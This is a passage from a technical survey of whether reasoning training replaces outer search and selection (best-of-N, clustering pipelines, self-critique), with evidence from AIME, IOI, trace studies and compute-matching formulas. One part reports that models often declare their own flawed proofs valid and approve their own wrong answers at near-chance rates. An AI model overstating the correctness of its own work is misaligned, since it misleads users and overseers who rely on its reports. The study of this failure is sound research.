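At launch, OpenAI reported that o1 scored 74% on AIME 2024 with one answer per problem, 83% with the consensus of 64 answers, and 93% when a learned scorer reranked 1,000 answers.

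The 74% that o1 scored with a single answer supports the function claim, that the chain of thought does what outer procedures used to do. GPT-4o scored 9.3% with one answer and 13.4% with a vote among 64. If o1 corrects mistakes and changes approach as OpenAI describes, it can do within one answer what critique and search did from outside. The support is indirect, because the scores don't reveal how either model reached its answers, and o1 may know more mathematics than GPT-4o.

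The other two scores count against the performance claim, that outer procedures add little to a reasoning model. The share of problems o1 got wrong fell from 26% to 17% with voting and to 7% with the scorer, so best-of-1,000 removed nearly three quarters of the errors that remained after o1's own reasoning. If each chain of thought already searched as thoroughly as best-of-N does, choosing among o1's answers would have made little difference. It likely helped in part because an early misreading of the problem can persist through a whole chain of thought, while a fresh sample may start from a better reading.

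The scorer's contribution to the last ten points is less clear, because OpenAI changed both the selection method and the number of answers. It did not report a vote among 1,000 answers or a reranking of 64.

The evidence for the performance claim is stronger on science questions. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult questions in biology, chemistry and physics, a vote among 64 answers raised GPT-4o's score from 50.6% to 56.1% and o1-preview's from 73.3% to 78.3%. It raised the full o1's score only from 77.3% to 78.0%, and slightly lowered its score in biology. Perhaps o1 gives the same wrong answer each time when it lacks a fact. A vote cannot help in that case, though a scorer that had the fact might.

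### From o1-ioi's pipeline to o3's own checks

OpenAI's fullest comparison of the two approaches comes from competitive programming. The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is a contest for high-school students with six problems worth 100 points each. Each problem is divided into subtasks, so a program that is too slow for the full problem can still earn points on an easier subtask, such as one with small inputs. Contestants may submit up to 50 programs per problem, and only the best result on each subtask counts.

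Earlier systems had relied on enormous numbers of samples. AlphaCode and AlphaCode 2, from DeepMind, generated up to a million programs per problem and used hand-designed rules to choose ten. OpenAI followed this approach for the 2024 contest, as *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes. It gave o1 more reinforcement learning on programming problems and called the result o1-ioi. It then built a selection pipeline around the model, which worked as follows:

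1. The model wrote 10,000 candidate programs for each subtask.
2. The model also wrote programs to generate random test inputs, and other programs to check that those inputs obeyed the rules of the subtask. The pipeline kept an input if at least 75% of the checkers accepted it.
3. The pipeline ran every candidate on 256 of these inputs and put candidates with identical outputs into the same cluster.
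4. It scored each candidate with a learned scoring function and took off points for errors on the generated tests or on the contest's public examples. A cluster's score was the average of its members' scores, minus a penalty for each member already submitted.
5. It submitted the best candidate from the best cluster, starting with the hardest subtask and rotating through the others.

The engineers also tuned the weights in the scoring rule by simulating earlier IOI contests. If the system had already solved an easy subtask, it threw out candidates for harder subtasks that disagreed with the easy subtask's solution on the same inputs.

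Under the same rules as the students, o1-ioi scored 213 points, which put it in the 49th percentile. Submitting 50 of its programs at random would have scored 156 on average, so the pipeline added nearly 60 points. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection, it would have scored 362.14, just above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. The model had therefore written programs good enough for a gold medal, but the pipeline did not select many of them.

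OpenAI also estimated the system's rating on Codeforces, a programming contest website. The model alone rated 1807. Rejecting programs that failed the public examples raised this to 2092, and the full pipeline raised it to 2214. Rejecting those programs, the simplest part of the pipeline, thus supplied about 70% of the gain.

OpenAI then tested early versions of o3, which were trained with much more reinforcement learning. On Codeforces, o3 reached a rating of 2724 without o1-ioi's pipeline. On the 2024 IOI problems, it scored 395.64 with 50 submissions per problem, comfortably above the gold threshold.

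OpenAI highlights a way o3 found to test its own work. When a problem is hard to check, o3 often writes a second program that is slow but simple enough to trust, and compares its output with that of the fast program written for submission. In OpenAI's example, which involves strings of letters, o3 generated random strings of one to four letters, ran both programs on them and checked for mismatches. The slow program would take far too long on a real contest input, but it finishes immediately on strings this short.

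This is the clearest evidence for the function claim in these reports. Engineers had designed a system in which o1-ioi wrote test inputs and an outside program compared the outputs. o3 learned to do part of this itself, and arguably improved on it. The clusters in the old pipeline showed only which candidates agreed with each other, and thousands of candidates can share a mistake. Agreement with a slow but correct program is much better evidence that a solution is right. However, o3 could do this only because it could run code, so it relied on an outside check as well as its chain of thought.

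OpenAI concludes that such techniques were "a more than adequate replacement" for the pipeline. The comparison doesn't quite support this, because much else changed between the two systems. OpenAI trained o3 with far more compute than o1. The o3 version that attempted the IOI problems was also later than the one behind the Codeforces rating and had seen newer training data. However, OpenAI says the contest took place after that version's training cutoff and that a search found no leaked problems.

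OpenAI still selected among o3's programs. It sampled 1,024 per problem and submitted the 50 that had used the most test-time compute, which is a form of best-of-N with the amount of reasoning as the score. The contest's scoring added a final selection step, since only the best submission on each subtask counted. OpenAI doesn't report what 50 random programs from o3 would have scored, or what o1-ioi's pipeline would have chosen from the same 1,024. The result shows that o3 could win gold without the old pipeline, but not whether the pipeline would have raised its score further.

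OpenAI simplified its methods again in 2025. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score at the International Olympiad*, the company entered that year's IOI with several general-purpose models, none trained for the event. A light program chose among their answers using another model and a basic heuristic, and only five of the 330 human contestants finished ahead of the system. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, suggested that by the following year the model itself might outperform any such program the team could write.

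OpenAI went further at the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) finals a few weeks later. It used "no bespoke test-time harness whatsoever", according to a statement by OpenAI's Mostafa Rohaninejad that the developer Simon Willison quotes on his blog. GPT-5 and an experimental reasoning model both wrote solutions. Solutions still had to be selected for submission, but the experimental model made that choice. The first submission was correct for 11 of the 12 problems.

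### Selection returns around open models

DeepSeek dropped step scores and tree search when developing R1, but returned to explicit search in November 2025 for mathematical proofs. A proof has no final number for a program to check, and *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that models trained on final answers often declare a flawed proof valid. When the researchers asked a model to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to claim success even where a separate verifier easily found errors. This seriously limits the function claim, because a model that has learned to check an equation or run a program may still judge its own arguments poorly.

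Their remedy combined training with search. They trained a verifier to find faults in proofs, used its scores to train the proof writer, and rewarded the writer for assessing its own work honestly. For the hardest problems they added an outer loop:

- The final model wrote 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times.
- The loop kept the 64 best-scoring proofs and paired each with eight of the critiques, favouring critiques that had found a fault.
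- The model rewrote the proofs in response.
- The loop repeated up to 16 times, or until a proof passed all 64 checks.

The system solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate contest, it scored 118 out of 120, compared with the best human score of 90. One model both wrote and checked the proofs, so training had taught it to critique and revise, but a separate program still organised these steps into a search.

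There was a similar return in programming contests. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) asked whether an open-weight model, one that anyone can download, could win IOI gold. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* describes their method, GenCluster, which follows o1-ioi's pipeline closely but ranks the clusters differently. A language model compares representative programs from two clusters and picks the better one. Each cluster is compared with ten randomly chosen others, and the clusters with the most wins rank highest.

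The team applied GenCluster to gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. From 5,000 programs for each subtask of the 2025 contest, it chose submissions that scored 446.75, above the gold threshold of 438.3. The team also tried other selection rules on the same pool of programs:

| How the 50 submissions were chosen | Score |
|---|---|
| Longest chain of thought | 277 |
| Largest clusters first | 300 |
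| At random | 300 |
| Clusters that agree most with the majority | 314 |
| Tournament, with a random program representing each cluster | 406 |
| Tournament, with the longest chain of thought representing each cluster | 447 |

Only the selection rule changed, so the table isolates the effect of selection much better than OpenAI's comparison does, though each score comes from a single run. A good rule added nearly 150 points to the score, even though the model had already reasoned at length. Choosing by majority agreement added little, probably because correct programs were rare on these problems.

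In the first row, choosing the programs with the longest reasoning did worse than choosing at random, although reasoning length did help to pick a representative within a cluster. This also bears on o3, because OpenAI used much the same rule. So did DeepSeek, for a high-compute version of V3.2 that scored 492 at IOI 2025. DeepSeek sampled 500 programs per problem, filtered them and submitted the 50 with the longest reasoning. If the rule works no better for o3 and V3.2 than for gpt-oss-120b, then it added little to their scores, and the confound weakens OpenAI's claim about training less than it seems to. Neither company has published a comparison of the rule with random choice.

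GenCluster uses a lot of compute. It wrote 5,000 programs for each of the contest's 39 subtasks, or 195,000 in total. This took about 7.3 billion tokens, and the tournament used about as many again. With only 50 programs per subtask, the score was 332.

Later systems needed fewer programs because they used feedback from the contest's grader, which tells contestants how many points each submission earned. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes an NVIDIA model that wrote 40 programs per round and was given the results of earlier submissions before the next round. The model scored 439.28 points at IOI 2025 with at most 2,000 programs per subtask.

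Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, developed this idea into GenCorrect. In each of five rounds, a model writes up to 200 programs for a problem, and the system submits ten that differ from one another as much as possible. The system then gives the model the points earned on each subtask and three of the most useful earlier programs, which the model uses in the next round to target the points still missing. The model writes at most 6,000 programs for the whole contest.

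The same team trained the models, so its results show what each stage contributed. On the 2025 problems, a small model called Nano-CC began at 130 points with a single answer per problem. Fine-tuning on another reasoning model's solutions raised this to 280, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 291. With GenCorrect it reached 468. A larger model, Ultra-CC, went from 304 to 502.

Reinforcement learning thus added 11 points and the outer procedure 177, but those figures exaggerate the contrast. The reinforcement learning run was short, and fine-tuning had already passed on what another model learned from its own training. GenCorrect also used 50 submissions, while the score of 291 was measured with only one. Nano-CC scored 361 after one round of ten submissions without feedback, and four more rounds of submissions and corrections added the remaining 107 points.

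The feedback matters because it gives a model information it could not get by thinking longer. At the ICPC, where the feedback is only whether a program passed every test, both models gained less than one extra problem from further rounds and soon levelled off.

In August 2026, Ficek and colleagues ran a version of Ultra-CC during the live IOI, under the contestants' time and submission limits but with up to 760 GPUs. It scored 535.4, against 498.27 for the best human. Beforehand, the team had compressed the model to run 3.7 times faster, although its single-answer score on the 2025 problems fell from 59.4% to 52.8%. They judged that, with a system selecting and correcting the model's answers, making more attempts would help more than improving each one.

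Training has been catching up with older pipelines, however. In tests by Ficek and colleagues, a single answer from gpt-oss-120b earned 40.7% of the points at IOI 2025 (about 244), while one from GLM-5.2, a newer open model, earned 66.0% (about 396). The better model therefore recovered roughly three quarters of what GenCluster had added to gpt-oss-120b, unless GLM-5.2 had seen the problems in training. Brown's forecast looks partly right on this evidence, because a new model can match last year's score without last year's pipeline. But the highest score in 2026 still came from a strong model used with a pipeline.

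### How far developers' reports can be trusted

R1 and Kimi k1.5 show that a model can reason well without tree search or process reward models, and o3 shows that a model can win IOI gold without a hand-built clustering system. DeepSeek's failure with tree search is harder to interpret, because its value model may have been poor or its limit on each node too tight, and another team might have fixed both.

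Showing that training replaced the older methods requires a comparison in which little else changes. OpenAI could have compared o3's score when 50 of its 1,024 programs were submitted at random with its score when o1-ioi's pipeline chose the 50. Similar scores would have shown that the pipeline was redundant for o3. The reports include such comparisons for o1-ioi and gpt-oss-120b, and in both cases selection helped a reasoning model considerably. The evidence that training made selection unnecessary comes from comparisons between different models.

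Developers also choose which results to publish. A company launching a model has reason to stress what the model can do alone, and a team presenting a pipeline has reason to pick a contest where pipelines help. Programming contests are unusually well suited to selecting among candidate answers, because candidates can be run on test inputs and an official grader credits the best of 50 attempts. A user who asks for advice on a cover letter has no such grader and receives only one answer.

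For the same reason, these results provide little evidence about whether reasoning models meet the goals of inference-time alignment. R1 did much better than R1-Zero on tests of human preference, but only after DeepSeek had trained it on general conversation and preferences. o1-preview was safer than GPT-4o on OpenAI's tests, but OpenAI had taught it safety rules and how to reason about them.

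## Studies of reasoning traces: search and self-critique inside the chain of thought

Benchmark scores can show that a reasoning model does well without an external procedure, but not what it does instead. R1 and other open-weight models write out their full chains of thought, so researchers can check whether the text contains the search and critique that older methods ran outside the model, and can edit the text to see whether the answer changes.

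### What would count as search or self-critique

A chain of thought contains search like that of Tree of Thoughts if the model considers more than one option, evaluates them, and uses the evaluation to decide which to pursue and when to backtrack. Self-critique, as in Self-Refine, requires the model to find a fault in what it has written and change its answer because of that fault. This excludes checks that find no fault, though they may still be worth making, and new answers that the model guesses without having found a fault in the old one.

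*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel et al., 2025) includes traces that show the difference. In one, R1 has to find the total number of bolts in a robe that takes 2 bolts of blue fibre and half that much white. It quickly gets 3, writes "wait", and gets 3 again. It then considers whether "half that much" could refer to something else, rules this out on grammatical grounds, and confirms 3 once more. This is very limited search, and there is no self-critique because there was no error to find.

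In a harder problem, R1 must count the ways 8 people can sit around a table if Pierre, Rosa and Thomas sit together. It first treats the three friends as a block. Six units can sit around a table in 5! = 120 ways, and the friends can sit in 6 orders within the block, which gives the correct answer of 720. R1 then fixes Pierre's seat and gets 240, which counts only the seatings with Pierre in the middle of the three. It detects that the results disagree, but gets 240 again in the thirteenth cycle of reconsideration. In the twentieth, it starts from the false claim that Rosa and Thomas must sit on either side of Pierre and gets 480.

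This trace has alternatives and backtracking, but the self-critique is poor. The model missed that Pierre can also sit at either end of the group, which adds 480 seatings to the 240 and restores the answer of 720.

Marjanović and colleagues had GPT-4o label 400 of R1's traces, 100 from each of four kinds of task, and inspected the labels themselves. R1 typically restates the problem, works through it to a first answer, and then reconsiders that answer several times. Sometimes it tries a new approach when reconsidering, but it often re-examines an idea it has already checked, which the researchers call rumination. Verbatim repetition increased with the difficulty of the maths problem. The researchers also warn that R1 may have learned part of this pattern by imitation, because DeepSeek filtered its training examples and had people correct some of them.

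### How often reflection corrects an answer

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how often R1 and seven other reasoning models correct themselves. They collected 3,427 solutions to maths problems from each model and used another language model to mark every point where the chain of thought reached a candidate answer. Human checkers accepted 94% of these marks in a sample. Over 90% of the reflections between one candidate answer and the next left the answer unchanged, and usually fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first candidate answer took up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

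These figures partly reflect how good the first answers were, since a model cannot correct an answer that is already right. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) therefore separates the share of wrong answers that revision corrects from the share of right answers that it makes wrong. If 90% of a model's first answers are right, correcting 18% of the wrong ones gains 1.8 points, but changing 2% of the right ones to wrong answers cancels that gain. A model can thus be reasonably good at finding errors and still show a small net gain.

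Kang and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on reasoning traces and measured how often the models corrected a wrong answer. The answer that followed a wrong one was right only about 4% to 6% of the time. Including more examples of successful correction in the training data did not raise this rate.

Even rare corrections can affect overall accuracy. Stopping Qwen3-8B at its first answer lowered its average accuracy from 84.7% to 80.9%, increasing its errors by about a quarter. The automatic detector that decided when to stop may have caused some of that loss.

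Reinforcement learning seems to help mainly by improving the first answer. Kang and colleagues compared two models before and after such training. First-answer accuracy rose by 7.7 points in the smaller model and 4.6 in the larger, while the contribution of later reflection grew by only 0.1 and 0.3. The models may still have learned to search, because the team counts everything before the first complete answer as forward reasoning, even if the model tries three methods and abandons two of them. Better search at this stage would also raise first-answer accuracy.

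*Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) covers some of this earlier stage because it includes checks of intermediate results. GPT-5 judged that about 85–95% of the rechecks had not exposed a mistake. The remaining 5–15% is a higher rate of correction than Kang and colleagues found for complete answers, and a long trace can contain many rechecks.

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked for clear changes of strategy partway through a trace. They used reinforcement learning to train models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on maths, cryptic crosswords and sliding-block puzzles, and GPT-4o labelled over a million traces. About 6.3% contained a change of strategy. For the smallest model, traces with a change were right 2.6% of the time and other traces 16.4%.

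Much of that gap comes from pooling the three tasks. Over 80% of the changes occurred in sliding-block puzzles, which the model almost never solved either way. On maths alone, the figures were 14.4% and 32.7%, and the gap shrank to about 8 points when the researchers compared attempts at the same problem. The remaining gap doesn't show that changing strategy does harm, because a model is probably more likely to change when an attempt is already going badly. The smallest model was also a weak example of a reasoning model, since training had raised its maths score only from 31% to 35%. The evidence on R1 is unclear, because the paper gives its rate of strategy changes as at most 0.25% in one place and 4.96% in another.

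The same study found that instructing the smallest model to reconsider its answers in a second pass still helped, raising its maths accuracy from 32.2% to 40.6%. The second pass corrected about 23% of the wrong answers and made about 23% of the right ones wrong. It raised accuracy only because most of the first answers were wrong, and at the same rates it would have lowered the accuracy of a model that was usually right.

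Newer models check their work almost every time, but the checks aren't reliable. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) tested ten agents that carry out tasks through a computer's command line, and found that they tried to verify 99.5% of their completed solutions. The checks missed many errors, and the agents fixed only about half of the errors they detected.

### Whether the written search drives the choice

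A model could also write out a search and then ignore it. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, using a board game in which players try to place four pieces in a row. They collected 9,696 traces from 14 models and used GPT-5 to turn each trace into a tree of the moves and replies the model had considered. On average, the models' deepest lines ran between 1 and 3.5 moves ahead, while earlier research on human players had estimated 4 to 6. Models that considered more candidate moves won more games. Looking further ahead made no significant difference once they controlled for the number of candidates.

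The team then tried to predict each move from the tree. One formula scored a candidate move by the position immediately after it, and another scored it by working backwards from the deepest positions, as a conventional game-playing program would. The first formula predicted the moves better for every model the team fitted.

An intervention on three models gave the same result. The team deleted parts of a trace and had the model choose its move again. Deleting all the analysis of the chosen move changed the choice in 32%, 39% and 60% of turns for the three models. Restoring only the paragraphs about that move and its immediate consequences cut these figures to between 2.5% and 4.5%. Restoring the deeper analysis as well lowered them by at most another 2.1 percentage points.

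The written reasoning therefore affects the move, but the deep lookahead hardly matters. These models propose several moves, judge each on its immediate result and play the best, which is more like best-of-N with a quick scorer than like tree search. This may not hold in mathematics, where it can take many steps to learn whether an approach works.

In *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured the influence of individual steps in mathematical reasoning. They slightly changed the numbers in one step, made the model answer immediately, and recorded how far its confidence in its original answer moved. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with those steps also altered, then averaged the sizes of the two effects. They call a step decorative if this average is at most half a percentage point. On the MATH benchmark, about 35% of Kimi-K2.6's steps and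 nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's were decorative.

Some of the decorative steps were self-checks. In one example, the researchers corrupted the earlier steps but left a correct check in place, and the model ignored the check and gave a wrong answer. However, their method makes the model answer immediately, so a step such as "try another method" can score near zero even if it would have redirected the rest of the reasoning.

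Extra text can also help without any search. Hanna and Corrado (2025), in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, treat a thought as an action that earns no reward and leaves the outside world unchanged, but affects what the model does next. They prove that a standard step of reinforcement learning will make the model switch to such an action only if the model already does better from the state it leads to. For example, writing "first convert everything to metres" might improve the next line because the base policy calculates better after text like that. Training can reinforce this habit even if the model doesn't compare alternatives.

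### Self-PRM: the model as judge of its own steps

Search also needs an evaluator, and many of the older methods used a separate reward model. *Is PRM Necessary?* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined whether reinforcement learning on final answers also makes a model a good judge of steps. It used ProcessBench, a test in which a model must find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. R1 scored 83.5 and QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, scored 83.7. The best dedicated process reward model in the comparison, with 72 billion parameters, scored 78.3.

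R1's training involved more than checking answers, so the researchers also trained a 7-billion-parameter base model by rewarding correct final answers, without labelling its reasoning steps. Its ProcessBench scores rose along with its accuracy, often sooner. Some of the early improvement may have come from learning to follow the test's instructions, which base models do poorly. Still, this is good evidence that rewarding correct answers can improve a model's judgement of reasoning steps.

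The researchers then had R1 and QwQ score their own answers and keep the best, a form of best-of-N that they call Self-PRM. The table shows the percentage of problems solved with 32 samples on two years of AIME and on CNMO, a Chinese olympiad.

| Model and test | Majority vote | Separate process reward model | Self-PRM | At least one sample right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ, AIME 2024 | 86.7 | 86.7 | 90.0 | 93.3 |
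| QwQ, AIME 2025 | 76.7 | 76.7 | 80.0 | 86.7 |
| QwQ, CNMO 2024 | 83.3 | 83.3 | 88.9 | 94.4 |
| R1, AIME 2024 | 86.7 | 86.7 | 86.7 | 93.3 |
| R1, AIME 2025 | 76.7 | 76.7 | 83.3 | 90.0 |
| R1, CNMO 2024 | 83.3 | 77.8 | 83.3 | 88.9 |

The gains from Self-PRM are small, though Feng and colleagues describe them as consistent. Each year's AIME has 30 problems and the CNMO set has 18, so Self-PRM beat majority voting by one or two problems in four of the six rows of results and tied it in the other two. QwQ's gain on CNMO disappeared with 64 samples.

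Self-PRM's precision was very low on hard problems. On one CNMO problem, QwQ approved 55 of its 64 solutions, but only 2 of those were right. R1 approved 39 of its own 64 solutions to the same problem, and 10 of those were right. Feng and colleagues suggest that R1 judges itself more reliably because it is the stronger solver. But R1 had also written more correct solutions, 19 to QwQ's 3. A random 39 of R1's solutions would have included between 11 and 12 correct ones on average.

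The same holds across all the hard problems that Feng and colleagues list. R1 approved 37 correct solutions and QwQ approved 6. If the models had approved the same number of solutions to each problem at random, about 36 of R1's and 5 or 6 of QwQ's would have been correct. On these problems, then, the models judged their own solutions hardly better than chance.

This is compatible with their high ProcessBench scores, because ProcessBench uses solutions written by other models. A model that has misread a problem may well repeat the misreading when it checks its own work. *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (2026) isolates this effect by changing only the checker and keeping the candidate answers, prompt and decision rule the same. Models accepted their own derivations as sound about ten times as often as an independent checker did, which made self-checking a net loss. Explicit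 training in verification may help, since *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that it made even small models much more accurate at judging their own solutions.

For the function claim, this suggests that reasoning models have learned to generate alternatives better than to choose among them, which helps explain why outside selection still raised the scores of o1 and gpt-oss-120b.

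### When in-context search beats independent samples

*When Does In-Context Search Help?* (Wolf, Wies and Shashua, 2026) derives how good a model's self-criticism has to be. If a solution takes n steps and the base policy gets each one right with probability p, an independent sample is right with probability pⁿ. When p is 0.8, that probability is about 1 in 800 for 30 steps and 1 in 650,000 for 60.

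In their model of in-context search, attempts follow one another in the same context. After each failure, the model flags one step as wrong and becomes less likely to repeat it. For a step a that follows the partial solution h, the update is

score(a | h) = base score(a | h) − η × (number of times flagged)

The scores are logits, so each flag divides the odds of taking that step by e^η. The main theorem rests on four assumptions:

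- From any correct partial solution, the base policy takes a correct next step with probability at least γ.
- After a failed attempt, the model flags the *first* wrong step with probability at least p_r, once that mistake has occurred in m_r earlier attempts.
- Flags change the model's later choices according to the formula above.
- The model never resumes from a partial solution that contains a flagged step.

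If there are at most W possible next steps at each point, the search finds a correct solution with probability at least 1 − δ within a number of attempts on the order of

nWm_r + (nW / p_r η) log(1/γ) + (1/p_r²) log(1/δ)

ignoring smaller logarithmic factors. For fixed values of the other quantities, this grows roughly in proportion to n, whereas the number of independent samples needed grows exponentially.

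Finding the first error matters because rejecting it also rejects everything built on it. In the seating problem, rejecting the claim that Rosa and Thomas must sit on either side of Pierre would have ruled out both 240 and 480. If a model notices errors only in the second half of an n-step solution, its chance of taking a correct first step may not improve for 2^(n/2) attempts, or about a million when the solution has 40 steps. Wolf and colleagues also prove that a model lowers its chance of success when it mistakenly endorses a wrong step and becomes more likely to take it. This is a concern for real models because most of their reflections endorse what they have already written.

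The paper also offers a reason why reinforcement learning might produce this kind of search. In a simplified setting where flags are right with probability p_r above one half, it proves that the best way to add another attempt is the same update with η = log(p_r/(1 − p_r)). If flags are right 80% of the time, each flag should cut the odds of repeating the step by a factor of four. Actual training may not find this optimum.

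The second assumption looks reasonable when a model checks other models' solutions. On ProcessBench, R1 found the first error in 72% to 84% of flawed solutions, depending on the problem set. The Self-PRM results make the assumption much more doubtful when a model checks its own solutions to hard problems. The theorem also counts attempts until a correct solution appears, with feedback only after failures, whereas a real model has to decide whether an attempt has failed. QwQ would have stopped too early on the CNMO problem where it approved 53 wrong solutions.

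The fourth assumption also often fails. Wolf and colleagues found that in many unsuccessful traces, the model looped back to partial solutions it had already rejected. They also cut traces from a small distilled version of R1 at regular intervals and sampled completions from each point to estimate the chance of success. In successful traces this chance generally rose, but most individual self-corrections barely changed it, some lowered it, and a few raised it greatly. In principle, in-context search can beat independent sampling by a wide margin, but current models only partly meet the conditions for it.

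### Hidden traces and unwritten search

Nearly all of this evidence comes from open-weight models. Chen and colleagues included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 in their tournament but left them out of the analysis because the models' developers release only summaries of the reasoning. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) had to count self-corrections in summaries for Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Such counts are hard to compare with counts from full traces, because a summary can leave out a false start or reduce ten checks to one. Outsiders also know about o3's self-written checks only from what OpenAI chose to publish.

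Even a complete trace may not record all of a model's search. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) studied models that reason through internal states instead of text. In 32% of cases, these models moved towards one answer and then abandoned it for another, and this backtracking improved accuracy by 34%. A model that writes its reasoning might also weigh options internally, so a trace with no backtracking doesn't prove that the model considered only one answer.

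## How to match compute between training and decoding

One answer from R1 used about as many tokens as twelve from GPT-4o, and o1 used 1,000 answers per problem to get its best AIME score. Comparisons like these can favour training or decoding, depending on which compute they include.

### What a compute-matched comparison includes

A comparison is compute-matched when both methods use the same total computation to serve the same number of queries. If T is a method's one-off cost, c its cost per query and M the number of queries, then

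total compute = T + cM

Pretraining drops out if both methods start from the same base policy. The rest of the bill includes:

- the answers a model generates during training (called rollouts) and the weight updates based on them
- the training of any reward model or prefix scorer
- every call to a reward model, during training or while serving users
- every token generated for a query, including hidden reasoning and rejected candidates

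Researchers usually count compute in FLOPs, which are single arithmetic operations. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) uses the standard estimates that a model with P parameters needs about 2P FLOPs for each token it generates and 6P for each token it trains on. A rollout token that the model generates and then trains on therefore takes as much compute as four tokens generated for a user.

Some algorithms run extra models. A KL penalty requires the base policy to process every rollout, and PPO also trains a value function (the critic). *Neural Thickets* (2026) puts PPO at 14P per token and GRPO, the critic-free algorithm behind R1, at 8P. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts generating a rollout and processing it again for the update as separate passes, which brings GRPO to 10P, so two papers' compute estimates for the same run can differ by 25%.

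A single total also hides what the compute paid for. Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, split it into three terms:

C_total = C_search + C_learning + C_reward

Training compute includes generating rollouts, updating weights and running reward models. Wilhelm and Kao trained a 3-billion-parameter model on maths problems under a fixed compute budget. When simple rules scored the answers, the runs with the highest training reward used about 72% of their compute on weight updates. With a 7-billion-parameter process reward model, the figure was about 44%. The reward model was more than twice the size of the model it scored and used much of the budget, so the lower figure does not mean that such training needs less learning.

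The third term counts the compute for running a reward model but not for training one. This omission is harmless if training and decoding use the same reward model, because the compute used to train it cancels out. It matters when a reasoning model learns from an answer-checking program but best-of-N needs a trained reward model.

### How other kinds of matching change the winner

Many studies match something easier to measure than total compute. In the cover-letter example, best-of-4 and a model trained to the target nearly tie when matched by KL divergence. When the comparison is matched by samples per query, the trained model's average reward is 1.26, compared with 0.50 for a single answer from the base policy. Neither comparison counts the compute used for training.

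Comparing methods at the same number of candidate answers can leave out the compute used to score those answers. *When To Solve, When To Verify* (Singhi, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) studied a verifier that writes out its reasoning before judging a solution. With 32 checks per solution, the verifier matched the accuracy of majority voting with a quarter as many solutions. But each check could be twice as long as a solution, so a checked solution took up to 65 times as much compute as an unchecked one. Measured by total compute, the verifier needed 8 times as much as majority voting to reach the same accuracy. At very large budgets, where voting had stopped improving, the verifier was more accurate.

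Matching methods by token count favours long chains of thought. For each new token, a model's attention mechanism processes all the earlier ones, so its total compute grows with the square of the length. By the formula in *Kinetics* (Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues, 2025), one 16,000-token chain of thought takes 16 times as much attention compute as sixteen 1,000-token answers, excluding the prompt.

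Sadhukhan and colleagues also count the time hardware spends fetching stored data about earlier tokens. Small models need a disproportionate amount of this storage. Qwen3-0.6B needs 3.5 GB for 32,000 tokens, almost three times the size of its weights, whereas Qwen3-32B needs only 8 GB. Sampling a small model many times was the most efficient way to solve most problems when they counted only FLOPs, but a 14-billion-parameter model with fewer attempts was more efficient once they included memory access.

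Latency, the time a user waits, favours parallel sampling. Sixteen answers can run on separate processors at once, but a model has to write a chain of thought one token after another, and extra hardware speeds up this sequential writing only a little. Zhao, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Scaling the Right Thing?*, spread a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model over four GPUs and made it only 1.7 times as fast on average.

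### When training pays for itself

Suppose training costs T and the trained model then costs a per query, while decoding with the base policy costs b per query. After M queries, the totals are T + aM and bM. Setting them equal gives the break-even number of queries:

M* = T / (b − a)

If decoding has a one-off cost of its own, such as training a scorer, that cost comes off T.

Bhatnagar (2026), in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, applies this formula to Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a model that generates images from text. An image takes 1.75 seconds on an A100 GPU, with or without reinforcement learning, and scoring it takes another 0.04 seconds. Best-of-16 therefore takes about 28.7 seconds per prompt. If training takes 1,000 GPU-hours, or 3.6 million seconds, then

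M* = 3,600,000 / (28.7 − 1.75) ≈ 134,000 prompts

The 1,000 hours are a round number. The owner of the training code says the actual run needs about 2,000 hours, which doubles the break-even point to 267,000 prompts. A newer method might lower the break-even point to about 36,000 prompts.

The formula can also be turned around to find how many base-policy images per prompt the same total compute would buy.

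| Prompts served | Base images per prompt at equal total compute |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 202 |
| 134,000 | 16 |
| 1,000,000 | 3 |

With the compute used for training, a service that handles few queries can sample hundreds of candidates per query, while one that handles many can sample only a few. The comparison also depends on whose compute is counted, because someone who downloads a trained model uses no compute to train it and saves compute from the first query.

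### The exchange rate for images

The break-even point compares compute, but the two methods may also differ in quality, so Bhatnagar also measures an exchange rate, the smallest N at which best-of-N from the base policy is as accurate as one image from the trained model. The test used 398 new prompts asking for particular objects, counts, colours and positions. An image counted as correct only if two automatic judges both rated it correct. The base policy was right 41.2% of the time and the trained model 68.0%.

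A perfect picker always finds a correct image if there is one, but it needs the judges' verdicts in advance. With such a picker, the exchange rate was 7.5, so best-of-N would use less compute than 1,000 hours of training for up to about 300,000 prompts. With an ordinary vision-language model as the picker, best-of-16 reached 58.8% and best-of-32 only 60.3%, so the base policy did not match the trained one within the range tested.

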